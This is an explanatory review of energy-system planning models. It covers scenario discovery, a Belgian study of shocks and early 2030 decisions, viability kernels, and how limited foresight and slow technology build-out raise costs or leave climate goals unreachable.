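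The main alternative is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (2015) credits to Friedman and Fisher. PRIM starts with a box containing every scenario. It repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures in the box, until the box reaches a minimum size. Thinner slices make the method more "patient". PRIM then sets aside the scenarios in the box and can look for another box among the rest.

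Analysts judge a box by its density, the share of scenarios inside it that fail, and its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains. (In the Belgian study, "coverage" means the share of scenarios that the tree classifies correctly.) According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), trees often score better on both measures, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. PRIM produces a series of boxes, so the analyst can choose how to balance density, coverage and simplicity. *REDS* (2019) cites an earlier comparison in which PRIM was more interactive and its results needed less tidying up.

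Coppitters and colleagues chose trees because the rules are easy to read and the same method works in both stages. Trees probably also suit their data better than PRIM does. Each shock has only six strengths, so even PRIM's smallest cut would remove about a sixth of the scenarios, which is too coarse to trim them gradually.

### What defeats a planner with perfect foresight

Carbon capture matters most. If it is available from 2040, the planner succeeds in 99.9% of scenarios and spends at most 6% of the total cost on it. Without carbon capture, the tree identifies four combinations that lead to failure:

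| Electrofuel imports in 2050 | Rise in energy demand | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | None |
| Under 110 TWh | Over 14% | None |
| 110 TWh or more | Over 43% | No conventional nuclear power by 2050 |
| 110 TWh or more | 35–43% | No conventional nuclear power by 2050, and either small reactors or geothermal power also unavailable |

The 14% threshold makes little difference. Demand can rise by up to 15% in each of four periods, with six equally likely levels each time, so the total increase exceeds 14% in about 95% of scenarios. Without carbon capture, imports below 110 TWh therefore almost always lead to failure.

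In the model, no early decision can make these scenarios succeed, so the researchers recommend trying to prevent the conditions behind them. Belgium could sign long-term contracts with fuel exporters, as buyers did in the early market for liquefied natural gas, and spread its imports over more suppliers. Coppitters and colleagues also warn that the 99.9% success rate depends on large-scale carbon capture being available exactly when the country needs it.

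The list of dealbreakers depends on how the model treats carbon capture. In the preprint, captured CO₂ could only be used as a raw material for fuels, not to offset other emissions. Carbon capture did not appear in the rules, and the main dealbreaker was the loss of electrofuel imports in 2050. The 2026 version allows offsetting and makes carbon capture all-or-nothing, on the grounds that a partial roll-out is unlikely when the technology needs pipelines, permits and public acceptance.

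### Fixing 2030 and revealing the shocks

Stage two begins with one of five decisions for 2030. In the *myopic baseline*, the planner makes the cheapest investments for 2030 without expecting any shocks. The researchers impose the other four decisions, whether or not they are the cheapest. Three of these come from Belgian policy documents: building renewables faster, investing early in hydrogen, and closing nuclear plants. The fourth, delaying renewables, represents political inertia.

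From 2035, the planner decides again every five years. In the electrofuel example above, the planner expects normal imports when choosing the 2030 investments. In 2035, 60% of the imports are missing, and the planner has to find the cheapest way forward with the existing equipment. Imports recover in 2040 and stop completely in 2045. The planner never starts to expect more shocks, however many have already happened. Coppitters and colleagues acknowledge that real investors would update their expectations, which could help them stay within the limits.

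A planner who sees only part of the period cannot manage a 30-year carbon budget. The researchers therefore set a limit for each step, chosen so that the limits add up to the same 1.5 billion tonnes. Kchaou, Coppitters and Contino (2026), in *Exploring Robust Early-Stage Decisions in Energy Transitions*, use the same model and budget and give a formula for yearly emissions $t$ years after 2020:

$$e(t) = 124\,(1 + mt)\,e^{-mt} \text{ million tonnes}$$

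A value of about 0.16 for $m$ gives the right total. The limit then falls to about 65 million tonnes in 2030, 21 million in 2040 and 6 million in 2050. In the study by Coppitters and colleagues, the planner can exceed a limit before 2050 if it incurs a heavy penalty and makes up the difference later, but it cannot exceed the 2050 limit.

The two stages therefore differ in more than foresight. A planner with perfect foresight can spread emissions over the years in any way that fits the budget and the 2050 target, while the planner in stage two has to stay close to a preset path. Some failures in stage two may be due to the path rather than to surprise.

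The results for the five decisions are:

| Decision for 2030 | What it involves | Scenarios managed | Total cost without shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic baseline | 28 GW of solar, 4.7 GW of offshore wind | 73% | €926 billion |
| Accelerated renewables | 104 GW of solar, 8 GW of offshore wind | 85% | €954 billion |
| Delayed renewables | No new solar or wind from 2025 to 2030 | 72% | €940 billion |
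| Hydrogen | Early investment in hydrogen technologies | 71% | €993 billion |
| Nuclear phase-out | No nuclear power from 2030 | 59% | €971 billion |

If nothing goes wrong, accelerating renewables costs €28 billion (about 3%) more than the baseline. The study describes this as an insurance cost. Both decisions include 20 GW of onshore wind, so most of the additional capacity is solar.

The nuclear phase-out probably does so badly partly because it permanently removes an option, while the other decisions determine what Belgium builds by 2030. In the preprint, the phase-out rules out future small reactors as well as the existing plants. The hydrogen decision is more expensive but works in more scenarios, which Coppitters and colleagues attribute to it not excluding any major technology.

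The researchers also plot a cost curve for each decision, again ranking its successful scenarios from cheapest to most expensive. Because each decision's scenarios are ranked separately, the same position on two curves may represent different scenarios. The gap between the curves therefore does not show how much more one decision would cost than another under the same shocks.

### What are the percentages shares of?

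The preprint states that the baseline's 73% is a share of the scenarios that passed stage one, not of all 1,000. All five decisions face the same scenarios, so they can be compared fairly, but the percentages make each decision look safer than it would across the full sample.

The main text of the 2026 article does not give the number of scenarios that passed, but it was probably roughly 500 to 780 of the original 1,000 if each shock's values are equally common. Under that assumption, carbon capture is available in half of the scenarios, and nearly all of those pass. The four combinations in the table of dealbreakers rule out about 22% of all scenarios, and some others probably fail too. If 600 passed, the baseline managed about 440, or 44% of the original 1,000. In the preprint, 53% of scenarios passed and the baseline managed 71% of those, or 38% of the total.

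Kchaou and colleagues report success rates of 29% to 61% for decisions made in 2035, using shocks of the same kind. These rates are not comparable with the higher ones for 2030, because they did not remove the hopeless scenarios first and set no cost ceiling. Their version of the model also works with monthly averages, which leave out hourly variation in wind and sunshine.

### Failures that only surprise produces

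Coppitters and colleagues fitted a second set of classification trees, one for each decision, to find out what the failures in stage two had in common. The three factors that stood out were the availability of carbon capture, electrofuel imports in 2045, and resistance to solar panels.

The preprint's importance scores measure how much each factor contributes to the tree's predictions and add up to 1. For the baseline, resistance to solar over the whole period scored 0.64, the loss of electrofuels in 2045 scored 0.19, and rising demand scored 0.17. The baseline planner builds solar at a moderate pace and expects to add more later. If public opposition then blocks new panels, the country may never get enough solar. A planner who knew about the opposition would build the panels before it started, because opposition in the model stops new installations but doesn't remove existing ones.

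With accelerated renewables, solar resistance dropped out of the top three factors, since the panels were already in place. Rising demand scored 0.46, and the loss of electrofuels scored 0.28 for 2045 and 0.26 for 2050. These scores come from the earlier version of the model, so they do not explain the exact percentages in the 2026 results.

Solar resistance is one of the main reasons that planners without foresight fail, but it does not appear in the dealbreaker rules from stage one. An analyst who stopped after stage one could easily conclude that it was a minor problem.

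### How much does the design shape the results?

The researchers drew each shock independently for each period. A complete halt to electrofuel imports from 2035 to 2050 therefore requires four worst-case draws in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,296. The sample probably contains one such scenario or none. In reality, an embargo in 2035 would make an embargo in 2040 much more likely. Different kinds of shocks can also occur together, for example when a war cuts several imports and weakens the currency.

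The preprint justifies treating imports separately partly on the grounds that they would come from different places. Belgium would get electricity from its neighbours, electrofuels from countries such as Morocco and Oman, and biofuels from countries such as Brazil. Coppitters and colleagues argue more generally that nobody knows how the shocks are correlated, and that assumed correlations could give a misleading sense of precision. This is a good reason not to rely on any one set of correlations. But the researchers could still run a second sample with long-lasting shocks and see whether the results change, without claiming that either sample is realistic.

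All the shocks in the study are harmful, so a planner who expects none is planning for the best scenario in the range. A planner who expected average conditions would probably prepare more. The lack of helpful shocks also favours building early. Technology costs follow a fixed path unless a shock raises them, so the study never tests a case in which a country buys 104 GW of solar by 2030 and panels then become unexpectedly cheap in 2035. Coppitters and colleagues leave helpful shocks, such as an abundance of electrofuels, to future work.

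The dealbreaker rules are mostly about conditions in 2050. According to the paper, a country can recover from an early disruption in later periods, whereas a disruption in 2050 leaves no time. This is partly because the test stops in 2050. A country that missed its 2050 target during an import crisis and met it in 2055 would count as a failure. Extra emissions in 2035 are also easier to make up for, because the planner can cut emissions further in later years. The preprint, which had a strict emissions limit at every step, did include a rule about 2045. The transition failed if electrofuel imports stopped by then, nuclear power was gone and demand had risen sharply. Other parts of the model changed between the two versions, so the emissions limits may not be the only reason for the difference.

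The model limits how fast people can replace heating systems and vehicles. In the preprint, they can replace at most a third of heating systems and half of vehicles in any five years. The model caps the total capacity of solar panels, wind turbines and power plants, but not how fast they can be built. Coppitters and colleagues say their model is a best case, so if the transition fails even when the country can build this quickly, it would also fail at a more realistic pace.

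That reply works for the dealbreakers but not for the comparison between early decisions. Accelerated renewables requires 104 GW of solar by 2030, nearly four times as much as the baseline and well above the 60 GW that Limpens and colleagues gave as Belgium's entire solar potential. If Belgium cannot build that much in time, the 85% success rate applies to a decision it cannot carry out. But limits on building speed would also make it harder to catch up after a slow start, so the baseline and the delayed option might do worse too. A smaller, achievable increase in solar could still be better than the baseline, but the study did not test one.

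The model also has a single planner who minimises the cost to the whole country. Real companies, households and governments have different aims, and they often delay investments or put them in the wrong places. Coppitters and colleagues again argue that dealbreakers in a perfectly coordinated country would probably persist or get worse in a real one. As with building speed, this is little help in judging which early decision is best, because investors might respond well to one policy and badly to another. Coppitters and colleagues suggest using models in which companies pursue their own interests and a market sets the prices, although such models have to represent the energy system in less detail.

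Finally, the researchers chose the five decisions by hand, so they may have missed better ones. Kchaou and colleagues instead had the model generate thousands of possible energy systems for 2035 that cost at most 10% more than the cheapest. They sorted these into five groups and tested a representative of each, along with the cheapest system. The cheapest succeeded in 44% of its trials, and three of the five alternatives did better. The best succeeded in 61%. It used somewhat less nuclear, wind and fossil fuel than the cheapest system and had already started importing electrofuels.

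*Identifying robust transition pathways under unexpected events* (Jourquin, 2026), a master's thesis from the same university, extends this approach to decisions in both 2035 and 2040. In the thesis, plans with a lot of solar and nuclear power tended to do well, whereas Kchaou and colleagues found that relying on wind was safer than relying on nuclear. The two studies use similar models and shocks, so the best mix of technologies seems to depend on which combinations the researchers test and when the planner has to commit to them.

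## How can an early decision make a later goal unreachable?

An early decision makes a goal unreachable when no later decisions can still meet every limit. In the Belgian study, the baseline's moderate pace of solar building probably made the goal unreachable in some scenarios where public opposition later blocked new panels.

### The viability kernel

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to study systems that have to stay within limits. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (1982), he contrasts it with methods that search for the best course of action. Those methods need information about the future to work out how well each course would perform. In viability theory, a course only has to stay within the limits at every moment to be acceptable.

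The theory describes the present by its *state*, which covers everything that affects what is possible later. For an energy plan, the state might consist of the existing power plants and the emissions so far. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one sequence of decisions meets every limit until the end of the plan. Let $K$ be the set of states that break no limit, and let $x(t+1) = f(x(t),u(t))$ give the next state from the current state $x(t)$ and the decision $u(t)$. Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2017), in *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries*, define the kernel for a plan that ends at time $T$, which in symbols is

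$$Viab(K,T) = \{x_0 \in K : \text{some } u(0),\dots,u(T-1) \text{ keep } x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \le T\}$$

An early decision makes a goal unreachable if it moves the system from a state inside the kernel to one outside it, even if the system has not yet broken any limit. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall ten metres away hasn't hit anything, but it is already outside the kernel because braking can't stop it in time. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) explains that the kernel can only shrink or stay the same as the planning period gets longer.

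Under this definition, an analyst can test whether an early decision has made the goal unreachable by running the model with perfect foresight from the state the decision leaves behind. If the run fails to meet the goal, the decision has made it unreachable in that scenario. If the run succeeds, the goal was still reachable, and a planner who then misses it does so because of ignorance or poor later decisions.

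Showing that a good end state exists does not show that it can be reached. In *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality*, Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2022) found 441 designs for a carbon-neutral European energy system that imports no energy, all within 10% of the lowest cost. They modelled the finished system but not the steps to build it, so Europe might be unable to build some of these designs in time.

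### A three-period example

Suppose a country needs 10 units of energy in each of three periods. It starts with a clean capacity of 2 and can at most double it each period, including the first. Fossil fuel supplies the rest and causes one unit of emissions per unit of energy. Total emissions may not exceed 12. If the country builds as fast as it can after the first period, the results are:

| Clean capacity in each period | Emissions if demand stays at 10 | Emissions if demand rises to 12 from period two |
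|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | 8 + 6 + 2 = 16 | 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 |
| 3, 6, 12 | 7 + 4 + 0 = 11 | 7 + 6 + 0 = 13 |
| 4, 8, 16 | 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 | 6 + 4 + 0 = 10 |

A first-period capacity of 3 keeps the goal reachable if demand stays at 10, but not if demand rises. A planner who knew demand would rise would have chosen 4 and met the goal, so the rising-demand scenario passes the perfect-foresight test. A planner who expected steady demand could reasonably have chosen 3. At the end of the first period, that planner has emitted 7 units and has 5 left. The country will emit at least 4 more units if demand stays at 10, but at least 6 if it rises. This state is therefore inside the kernel if demand stays steady but outside it if demand rises.

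If capacity can take any value, the country needs at least 2.67 in the first period if demand is steady and at least 3.33 if it rises. A capacity between those two numbers is enough for steady demand but too low for rising demand, and the problem isn't apparent until the shock arrives.

*Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017), a study of disease control, defines a stricter kernel for such cases. This *robust viability kernel* contains only states from which a single strategy meets the limits in every scenario. The country's starting position qualifies because building 4 meets the limits whether or not demand rises. Once the country has chosen 3, its position no longer qualifies. Adding scenarios can shrink the robust kernel but never enlarge it. Building 4 also has a cost that turns out to be unnecessary if demand stays the same.

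The shock makes the goal unreachable because the country faces both a limit on building and a limit on total emissions. If it could triple its capacity in period two, it could go from 3 to 9 and emit only 10 in total. If the emissions limit applied only to period three, choosing 3 would also work, since clean capacity would reach 12 by then.

### When a path remains but costs too much

In the example, no amount of money would let a country that had chosen 3 reach the goal, which is called strict foreclosure. In practice, the goal often remains reachable but is very expensive. Keppo and Strubegger allow for this in their model by letting an industry grow faster than its normal limit if the planner pays extra for each additional unit. If the country in the example could buy one extra unit of clean capacity in period two, it would have 7 instead of 6, and its total emissions would be exactly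 12. Reaching the goal would then depend on how much it was willing to pay.

A cost ceiling restores a sharp boundary between reachable and unreachable goals. Money already spent becomes part of the state, and the ceiling becomes one of the limits, as in the Belgian study. Any conclusion about whether a goal is reachable then holds only as long as the ceiling does. Aubin points out that a system in trouble at the edge of its limits can either change course or widen the limits. A government that raises its emissions budget or cost ceiling has widened the limits and is therefore pursuing a different goal.

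Reports of "infeasible" model runs do not always distinguish goals that are impossible from goals that are too expensive. *Locked into Copenhagen pledges* (Riahi, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) summarises AMPERE, a project that compared nine global models of energy and climate policy. Some of the models failed to solve because they had no more ways to cut emissions or because technologies could not spread fast enough. But a run could also count as infeasible because the carbon price had risen so high that the program stopped working, which is closer to "too expensive" than to "impossible".

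### How options close

Energy infrastructure lasts a long time. Riahi and colleagues put typical lifetimes at 30 to 60 years, so a coal plant that opens in 2030 could still be running in 2080. This alone rarely makes a goal strictly unreachable, because the owner can close the plant early and lose the rest of its value. The problem becomes harder if a whole industry can shrink only gradually. Keppo and Strubegger's model includes such a limit:

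$$a_t \ge \alpha_d\, a_{t-1} - \delta_d$$

Here $a_t$ is the activity of a technology in period $t$, $\alpha_d$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\delta_d$ is a fixed amount that lets the activity eventually reach zero. If $\alpha_d$ is 0.7 and $\delta_d$ is zero, coal power can fall no faster than from 10 units to 7 and then to 4.9 over two periods, however little of the emissions budget remains.

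A similar limit applies to growth:

$$a_t \le \alpha_g\, a_{t-1} + \delta_g$$

The growth factor $\alpha_g$ is greater than 1, so an early shortfall in capacity multiplies under this kind of limit. The term $\delta_g$ lets a new technology start from nothing. In the three-period example, where $\alpha_g = 2$ and $\delta_g = 0$, each unit of capacity missing in period one means two fewer units in period two and four fewer in period three. To let the planner pay for faster growth, Keppo and Strubegger add a term $\beta_g\, g_{t-1}$ to the right-hand side, where $g_{t-1}$ can be no larger than $a_{t-1}$. This raises the maximum growth factor from $\alpha_g$ to $\alpha_g + \beta_g$.

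Past building affects how much a country can build later, partly through know-how. In the European model of Mannhardt and colleagues, how much a country can build depends on a "knowledge stock" of its past installations, with a smaller contribution from its neighbours' experience. The stock loses 10% of its value a year, so a gigawatt installed in 2000 counts as only 0.12 gigawatts by 2020. The researchers call this rate conservative, because historical estimates range from 10% to 40%. A country that stopped installing wind turbines for ten years could start again only slowly, because it would have kept 35% of its know-how at a 10% annual loss and less than 1% at a 40% loss.

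An emissions budget that covers many years also closes off later options, because every tonne of CO₂ emitted now leaves less for the remaining years unless someone later removes CO₂ from the air. Mannhardt and colleagues give Europe's electricity and heating sectors a budget of 9.9 billion tonnes of CO₂ for 2022 to 2050. At the recent rate of about 1.3 billion tonnes a year, the sectors would use it up in less than eight years.

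Permanent closures remove options that may seem unnecessary at the time. In AMPERE, if the world starts cutting emissions at once, ending investment in new nuclear plants after 2020 raises costs less than any other restriction on technology, and every model still meets the strict climate target. If climate policy stays weak until 2030, only 67% of the models meet the target without new nuclear plants, compared with 78% when all technologies are available. Existing plants keep running until the end of their lives in these scenarios, so closing them early could do more damage.

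Missing infrastructure can hold back a technology that works. Pickering and colleagues leave hydrogen for road vehicles and home heating out of their designs, partly because it would require overhauling the transmission network and the equipment people use. Electric cars and heat pumps need charging points, stronger local grids and clean electricity. Mannhardt and colleagues find that if the power sector is slow to phase out fossil fuels, heating remains carbon-intensive too.

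These mechanisms can affect sectors that seem unrelated. In Keppo and Strubegger's comparison, the planner with 30-year foresight builds too little nuclear power and has to burn more plant material to generate electricity. This leaves less for ethanol, which supplies 38% of transport fuel in 2100, compared with 59% under perfect foresight. Methanol, made mostly from coal, fills most of the gap. Those runs had no climate target, so the early decisions changed the fuel mix but did not make a goal unreachable.

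### Short foresight combined with slow building

Mannhardt and colleagues tested whether short-sighted planning is enough to make Europe miss its climate goals, or whether slow building is also necessary. They ran their model of 28 countries with either perfect or four-year foresight, and with either unlimited building speed or a limit based on the knowledge stock:

| Foresight | Free deployment | Constrained deployment |
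|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Meets the goals | Meets the goals, with higher emissions at first and steeper cuts later |
| Four years | Meets the goals | Exceeds the emissions budget by 26% |

The goals are to stay within the budget of 9.9 billion tonnes and to reach carbon neutrality by 2050. The model works in two-year steps. At each step, the planner knows how much of the budget is left, but it cannot foresee the budget running out until less than four years beforehand. It can exceed the budget at a penalty of €5,000 a tonne. Every way of cutting emissions in the model costs less than that, so the planner exceeds the budget only as a last resort, and the researchers can measure by how much.

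Earlier studies usually gave short-sighted planners yearly emissions limits or carbon prices. This makes the planners' task easier, because somebody with a longer view has already decided how to spread the effort over time. Mannhardt and colleagues limited yearly emissions only in 2030 and 2050, the target years in European Union law.

With short foresight and slow building, wind and solar make up 51% of generating capacity in 2024, compared with more than 60% in the perfect-foresight runs. When the planner sees the emissions budget running out, the wind and solar industries are too small to expand quickly enough. Emissions pass the budget around 2030, and the overshoot keeps growing until the 2040s. The planner then has to overbuild. By 2050, it has over 60% more renewable capacity than a planner with perfect foresight and unlimited building speed, and its total costs are 23% higher. That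 comparison changes both foresight and building speed, so short-sightedness alone does not explain the whole difference.

The planner can avoid this failure with either longer foresight or faster building. With ten years of foresight, it stays within the budget at a wide range of building speeds. With four years, it succeeds if every technology can expand as fast as solar power has in the past, a growth rate of 29%. The main runs use 13%, the record for onshore wind. Faster growth reduces the foresight needed because industry can respond to the problem in less time.

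Ten years of foresight may not be enough in practice. The model leaves out construction times, because otherwise a planner with four-year foresight would never start a project that took five years. Nuclear plants and other slow projects would need more notice. The runs also contain no surprises, and a ten-year view would not help against a shock that comes without warning.

The experiment does not show when the goal becomes unreachable. The planner's foresight remains limited even after the problem falls within its planning horizon, so poor later decisions may cause some of the overshoot. A perfect-foresight run starting from the 2026 system would show how much of the overshoot was still avoidable at that point.

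### Can a carbon price replace foresight?

Mannhardt and colleagues also tried guiding the short-sighted planner with a carbon price instead of a budget. An optimising model with an emissions budget also calculates the value of relaxing that budget by one tonne, which can serve as a carbon price. The researchers took these prices from the two perfect-foresight runs and charged them to the planner with four-year foresight and constrained deployment.

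| Run that supplied the price | Price per tonne in 2022 | Price per tonne in 2050 | Budget overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight, free deployment | €43 | €168 | 29–83% |
| Perfect foresight, constrained deployment | €107 | €418 | Under 10% |

The size of the overshoot depends on how fast technologies can grow, and the prices in the second row are for a rate of 13%. The lower price fails because it is based on the assumption that industry can expand as soon as it needs to. It sets back early-stage technologies the most. Compared with the higher price, it delays reaching the European Union's 2030 target for renewable electricity by at most two years and its target for renewable heating by four, but it delays underground storage of CO₂ by up to 13 years. The planner has to start building storage while there are still cheaper ways to cut emissions, or it will not be large enough later.

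So the right price can largely make up for a planner's limited foresight, but someone with perfect foresight has to calculate it first. If demand rose unexpectedly, as in the three-period example, the price would be based on the wrong forecast, and the planner would probably still build too little.

### Targets for 2050 that keep later goals open

Governments may have to act before they agree on a long-term goal. O'Neill, Riahi and Keppo (2010), in *Mitigation implications of midcentury targets that preserve long-term climate policy options*, calculated how much the world would have to cut emissions by 2050 to keep various goals for 2100 within reach. They used the short-sighted version of the MESSAGE model with two separate 50-year blocks. In the first block, the planner meets a target for 2050 without knowing anything about later decades. In 2050, the planner learns the goal for 2100, future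 demand and technology costs, and then plans the rest of the century. If the planner still cannot meet the goal, the state of the world in 2050 was outside the kernel, at least in this model.

One goal was to keep greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million (ppm) of CO₂ in 2100. In the main scenario, this goal becomes unreachable if yearly emissions in 2050 are above about 10.5 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with 8.3 billion in 2000. Costs rise almost vertically near that threshold. But they are roughly the same between 7 and 10 billion tonnes, because spending more before 2050 saves a similar amount afterwards. A government unsure of the exact threshold could therefore stay safely below it at little or no extra cost.

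Stricter climate goals leave less room to delay emissions cuts. For a 50% chance of keeping warming below 2 °C in 2100, emissions in 2050 had to be at least about 20% below their 2000 level. The cheapest cut was only slightly larger, at 22–35%. In a second scenario, with higher energy demand and slower technical progress, even a cut of more than 50% was barely enough.

O'Neill and colleagues also show what it costs to keep a strict goal open and then not use it. Emissions of 7 billion tonnes in 2050 are just low enough to keep 480 ppm reachable. From there, the world's energy system costs about $46.5 trillion over the century if the world chooses 480 ppm, $45 trillion if it settles for 550 ppm, and $44.5 trillion if it settles for 600 ppm. A planner who had known from the start that 600 ppm was acceptable could have paid less by emitting more before 2050, but that would have made 480 ppm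 unreachable.

These thresholds are often looser than the targets in policy debates. For 490–535 ppm, scenarios reviewed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had 2050 emissions 30–60% below the 2000 level. O'Neill and colleagues found that the main scenario could still reach that range with 2050 emissions 20% above the 2000 level, although at a much higher cost than necessary. The IPCC's scenarios were mostly the cheapest routes to a known goal, and a planner can stray some way from that route before the goal becomes unreachable. *The relationship between short-term emissions and long-term concentration targets* (van Vuuren and Riahi, 2011) reviewed newer scenarios and also found more flexibility in the timing of early cuts than the IPCC had reported.

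Some of this flexibility comes from a generous definition of success. O'Neill and colleagues count a goal as met if the world meets it in 2100, even after temporarily exceeding it, and every run at the edge of feasibility in the main scenario exceeds the goal before 2100. They also consider only technical limits, and political limits could make a goal unreachable much sooner.

### Delaying action until 2030

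AMPERE applied a similar two-stage design to a nearer date. Around the time of the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, governments had pledged to limit their emissions by 2020. Riahi and colleagues took a weak reading of these pledges and extended the same level of effort to 2030. They then limited total CO₂ emissions for 2000–2100 to 1,500 billion tonnes, which corresponds to about 450 ppm. In these scenarios, the world had used about 70% of that budget by 2030.

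Two of the nine models could no longer meet the target, although one of them could if energy demand was unusually low. In the others, the median cost over the century was about 30% higher than with immediate action, with increases ranging from 1% to 55%. The 30% figure excludes the two models that failed, so it understates the harm from delay. Emissions also had to fall by an average of 7% a year between 2030 and 2050, instead of 3.7%. For comparison, France managed about 2% a year between 1980 and 2000, when it was expanding nuclear power.

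Delay also made the target more dependent on particular technologies. With immediate action, the target could be met without carbon capture in 63% of the models, compared with only 22% after weak action until 2030. For a looser target of 550 ppm, the delay made little difference to costs because the pledges were already close to the cheapest path.

The GCAM model handled the delay better than most because it could remove large amounts of CO₂ later, mainly by burning plants for energy and storing the carbon underground. This would require expanding energy from plants to about 800 exajoules a year, when the world's total energy use was about 500. Even then, the chance of exceeding 2 °C at some point was about 84%, compared with a median of 47% across the models. Removing CO₂ later can bring total emissions back within a budget, but it does not prevent the warming in the meantime.

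*Evaluating multiple emission pathways for fixed cumulative carbon dioxide emissions* (2016) describes a three-model comparison by Luderer and colleagues in which the 450 ppm target became unachievable if the same delay lasted until 2030. The target was still achievable in seven of the nine AMPERE models, so the date at which a goal becomes unreachable depends heavily on the model.

Mathias and colleagues later calculated the kernel itself. They used DICE, a simple model of the world economy and climate, and assumed that the share of emissions the world avoids can at most double every five years, much like clean capacity in the three-period example. The goal was to keep CO₂ below 550 ppm until 2100. Unlike the 550 ppm targets above, this one counts CO₂ alone.

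| Climate policy starts in | Lowest possible peak in CO₂ | Smallest cut by 2055 that can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 440 ppm | 33% |
| 2025 | 495 ppm | 35% |
| 2035 | 538 ppm | 46% |

If effective policy starts after 2035, every path exceeds 550 ppm. Being able to cut emissions faster helps, but with diminishing returns. Raising the maximum increase in the avoided share from 20% to 40% every five years enlarges the kernel more than raising it from 40% to 100%. These figures are approximate because each variable can take only 11 values in the calculation.

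Mathias and colleagues also looked for ways to bring CO₂ back down to 350 ppm by 2100. They found none unless the world could remove more CO₂ than it emitted, even when the share of emissions avoided could quadruple every five years. With such removal allowed, the goal was reachable only if the world abandoned business as usual by 2020.

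## How much does limited foresight change a model's results?

Modellers can measure the effect of limited foresight by running one model twice on the same data, once with perfect foresight and once with limited foresight. The published differences range from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of pounds. Most of this spread comes from how fast each study lets the planner build, how much it lets the planner emit, and what the planner fails to foresee. Some of it comes only from how the modellers count costs.

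### The paired runs

Keppo and Strubegger compared perfect and limited foresight for the world's energy system, and Yuwono and colleagues did so for Indonesia's electricity supply. Fuso Nerini, Keppo and Strachan, in *Myopic decision making in energy system decarbonisation pathways*, used a model of the United Kingdom that the British government has used to assess its carbon budgets. Heuberger, Staffell and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of myopic decision-making and disruptive events in power systems planning*, studied British electricity. Poncelet, Delarue and colleagues, in *Myopic Optimization Models for Simulation of Investment Decisions*, studied a simplified power system based on Belgium's. *Impact of different forecast horizons in energy system simulation*, from the Technical University of Munich, covers a simplified German energy system. Schmidt's storage study also ran one model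 with both perfect and limited foresight, but its planner lacks knowledge of the weather rather than of investment conditions.

| Study | System | Limited foresight | Difference from perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and Strubegger | World, 2000–2100 | 30-year windows | Over 25% more CO₂ in 2100 |
| Fuso Nerini and colleagues | UK, to 2050 | 20-year windows | Over £100 billion extra cost |
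| Fuso Nerini and colleagues | UK, to 2050 | 10-year windows | Over £500 billion extra cost |
| Heuberger and colleagues | UK electricity, 2015–2050, high demand | 5-year steps | 9% higher total cost |
| Poncelet and colleagues | Belgian-style electricity | 10-year windows | Almost 35% more emissions |
| Yuwono and colleagues | Indonesian electricity, 2020–2100 | 20-year steps, preset emissions | 0.2–2.4% higher total cost |
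| Schmidt | UK, Germany and Spain, 2050 | One month of weather | 7–25% more solar capacity |
| *Impact of different forecast horizons in energy system simulation* | Germany, 2020–2060 | Myopic | Similar total cost |

### Slow building makes short foresight expensive

Keppo and Strubegger set no climate target, so limited foresight in their model mainly hides the fact that cheap oil and gas will run out. The run with limited foresight uses these fuels up faster, and by the time the shortage comes into view, nuclear power and large solar plants cannot grow quickly enough to fill the gap. In 2100, the run with perfect foresight produces almost 40% more nuclear power than the run with limited foresight, which burns over 50% more coal. Oil then costs about $120 a barrel (in 1990 dollars) under limited foresight, instead of $90.

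The early savings are small by comparison. Up to 2050, the planner with perfect foresight invests only 3–4% more than the short-sighted one. Discounting makes the difference in total cost look even smaller, because most of the damage comes late in the century.

In the British runs, greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 must be 80% below their 1990 level. All the planners follow the same emissions path, set by the country's five-year carbon budgets and then a straight line down to 2050. With perfect foresight, the planner starts building networks for electric and hydrogen vehicles immediately. With 20-year windows, it meets the early budgets more cheaply with hybrids and gas-powered vehicles. Electric and hydrogen vehicles then cannot spread fast enough, and transport ends up emitting about 20 million tonnes a year more than with perfect foresight.

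Other sectors have to make up for this. In 2050, a kilowatt-hour of electricity causes 114 grams of CO₂ with perfect foresight, 36 grams with 20-year windows and 9 grams with 10-year windows. The planner with 10-year windows needs over 80 gigawatts (GW) more renewable capacity than the one with perfect foresight, because it has no cheaper way left to stay on the path.

Fuso Nerini and colleagues then doubled and halved the maximum growth rates of low-carbon technologies. The table gives the approximate extra cost compared with the standard perfect-foresight run:

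| Maximum growth rate | 20-year windows | 10-year windows |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Close to zero | £250 billion |
| Standard | £100 billion | £500 billion |
| Halved | £400 billion | Target missed |

With 10-year windows and slow growth, the planner can cut emissions by only about 70%, and even that costs £250 billion more than an 80% cut in the standard run with perfect foresight.

Slow growth costs even a planner with perfect foresight a little over £150 billion, so short-sightedness accounts for about £250 billion of the £400 billion. That is still more than twice the figure at standard growth rates. Mannhardt and colleagues found the same interaction in Europe, where the planner exceeded its emissions budget only when foresight was short and building was slow.

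The measured effect of limited foresight also depends on when the study ends. In the British model, total spending until about 2040 was lower with 20-year windows than with perfect foresight. A model that ended in 2035 would have missed most of the cost of delay.

### Waiting for a breakthrough

Heuberger and colleagues estimate how a "unicorn technology", a breakthrough that would make clean power much easier, affects costs. Their main example is a gas-fired power plant that captures all of its CO₂ and becomes available in 2035. If the planner knows such a technology is coming, total costs fall by 13%. If the country waits for one that never appears, it pays 61% more by mid-century than if it had deployed existing low-carbon technologies early.

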